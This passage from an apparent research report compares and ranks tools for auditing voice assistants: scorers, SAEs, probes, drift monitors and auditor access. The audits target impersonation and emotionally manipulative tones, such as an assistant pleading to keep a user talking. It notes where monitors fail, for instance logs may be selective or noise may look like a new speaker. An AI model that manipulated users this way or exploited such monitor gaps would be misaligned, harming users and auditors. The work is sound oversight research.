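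The threshold is a weak comparison. Half of the 128 test clips contained drift, so a program that always answered "drift" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 66.7 per cent, which is higher than the threshold's. The researchers also created the drift, by joining recordings of different speakers or fading one into another. They argue that real cases are too rare and ambiguous to study systematically, but using artificial drift leaves it unclear how well the method would work on a deployed assistant. The method is also slow for live use. The clips lasted at least nine seconds, so the first comparison would need about six seconds of speech.

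### The seven investments compared

| Investment | Audit question | Needs weights? | Shown so far | Cost | Depends on | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared generated speech | Does the delivery change with the user's situation? | No | Large rated sets of TTS clips, without user states | About 100 listener hours for a pilot, plus recording | A way to fix the reply's words | New generators may sound different |
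| Validated scorers | How often does a voice or tone occur? | No | Correlation of 0.785 with ratings of emotion match | Moderate, with regular updates | Rated speech | They may miss small differences |
| Open models with SAEs | Which internal features change the voice? | Yes | Control of laughter, pitch and loudness in TTS | One GPU to train an SAE, more to collect hidden states | Scorers and listeners | Features may have wrong names or miss the cause |
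| Readouts | What led to this tone? | Yes | Accurate probes, but weak links to steering | Low once hidden states are available | Open models or developer access, and labels | The model may not use what the probe detects |
| Separate codecs | Did the voice setting change? | No, but the developer must retrain | Partial separation of speaker and content | High | Tests for leakage | Identity may leak into other tokens |
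| Auditor access | Where did the voice come from? | No, if the developer does the reruns | Replay in open models | Storage, privacy and legal work | Developer cooperation | Logs may be incomplete or selective |
| Live drift monitors | Is the voice changing now? | Only for monitors that use hidden states | F1 of 90.7 per cent on artificial drift | Low for audio monitors | Speaker scorers | Laughter or noise may look like a new speaker |

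These differences lead to separate rankings for the two kinds of audit.

| Rank | Impersonation | Emotional manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditor access | Shared generated speech |
| 2 | Validated scorers | Validated scorers |
| 3 | Shared generated speech | Auditor access |
| 4 | Live drift monitors | Open models with SAEs |
| 5 | Separate codecs | Readouts |
| 6 | Open models with SAEs | Separate codecs |
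| 7 | Readouts | Live drift monitors |

### Why access comes first for impersonation

Starting with labels and scorers is probably the wrong plan for impersonation, because speaker identity already has plentiful labels and existing speaker-recognition models are good enough to find suspicious replies for an auditor to listen to. The auditor can then use logs and reruns to check whether the voice came from the conversation, which can't be determined from the audio alone. Logs and reruns don't require any advance in interpretability.

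Scorers may deserve to come first because auditors investigate only the replies they notice. If a scorer misses a cloned voice that people would recognise, nobody will ask for the logs. This is a serious risk with new generators, so the chance that access should come first is perhaps only 70 per cent.

Internal methods rank low because current features describe types of voice better than particular people. Diwan and colleagues grouped the first 92 features that passed their automatic checks, and 72 of them corresponded to voices such as male narrators or breathy female storytellers. A typical feature that passed the checks responded to recordings with 26 speaker labels, although some labels may belong to the same person. Such a feature could show that an assistant sounds like an audiobook narrator, but not which narrator.

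The order of the last three is much less certain. A readout would rank higher if it warned of a voice change before the user heard it, especially if it gave more warning than a short playback delay would.

### Why labels come first for emotional manipulation

I am about 85 per cent confident that the plan is right to put shared, labelled speech and validated scorers first for emotional manipulation. Some internal methods don't need them, because software can measure pitch or speaking rate well enough. But a claim that a voice sounds pleading eventually has to be checked with listeners, whether the evidence comes from an SAE, a probe or an ordinary test of the output. The speech comes before the scorers because researchers need it to train and check them.

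Labels can also reduce the need for more complex methods. Diwan and colleagues compared SAE features with average differences between labelled groups of hidden states. In Qwen3-TTS and the Fish models, the average differences changed the intended property of the voice by a similar amount and had fewer side effects on other properties. Those labels came from software, but listeners' labels for pleading or warmth would allow the same comparison for emotion.

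Access ranks ahead of readouts, contrary to the plan, but with only about 60 per cent confidence. A developer can make the contrast test possible now by letting an auditor hold the reply's words constant. Readouts would first need suitable models and reliable labels, then evidence that they detect something the model uses. They still deserve funding because they might show whether a model estimates what will keep a particular user talking and changes its voice accordingly, a question that behavioural tests handle badly.

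One convincing experiment would move readouts into third place. Researchers would have to predict an unrequested pleading tone from hidden states in new conversations, then remove the tone by changing those states without changing the words. Open speech-to-speech models rank just above readouts because they are the natural place to try this. Drift monitors rank last, with high confidence, because an assistant can plead without changing its apparent identity.

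### Would better external tests be enough?

Some people would fund only the recordings, scorers and access. They could argue that users hear the output, not the hidden states, and that an auditor can check any repair by rerunning the test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this view some support in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internal mechanisms. They list the question of when it is necessary to understand those mechanisms as an open problem, and say it is unclear whether current methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss.

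This argument is strong for impersonation and for deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. It is weaker for problems that occur only in unusual conditions. Suppose an assistant offers ten languages and ten preset voices, and an auditor wants to test each combination with users in five moods. To rule out an imitation rate of 1 in 1,000 in each of the 500 resulting combinations, the auditor would need about 3,000 replies per combination, or 1.5 million in total. At ten seconds per reply, that is almost 4,200 hours of audio. Software could process it all, but the results still wouldn't cover users in any other mood.

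An internal method could show which conditions activate the features behind an imitation, so that auditors could test those conditions first. Researchers have not yet shown that this works for voices. Until they do, it makes sense to spend most of an audit budget on external tests and a smaller research budget on internal methods.

### Will new architectures make the tools obsolete?

Spending on internal tools could also be wasted if developers change their designs every year. Diwan and colleagues found that steering with SAE features already works unevenly across current systems. Steering pitch this way worked well in Qwen3-TTS and the Fish models but poorly in Higgs TTS 2. In Higgs TTS 3, steering with SAE features severely degraded the speech. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers, the design behind most current language models, as another open problem.

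Still, the same study applied one procedure to six systems, so researchers can reuse a method even when they have to train new SAEs. Training an SAE takes a single GPU, so replacing one is affordable if the developer makes the model's hidden states easy to collect. Funders should therefore favour software that works with several models over a detailed catalogue of one model's features.

External tools also become outdated. Ge and colleagues found that emotion classifiers lose accuracy on speech from unfamiliar generators, so a shared set of generated speech would need new clips as new systems appear. The user recordings, reply texts and listener instructions would stay useful much longer. A grant for the shared set should pay for those once, and for new generated clips and listener ratings every year.
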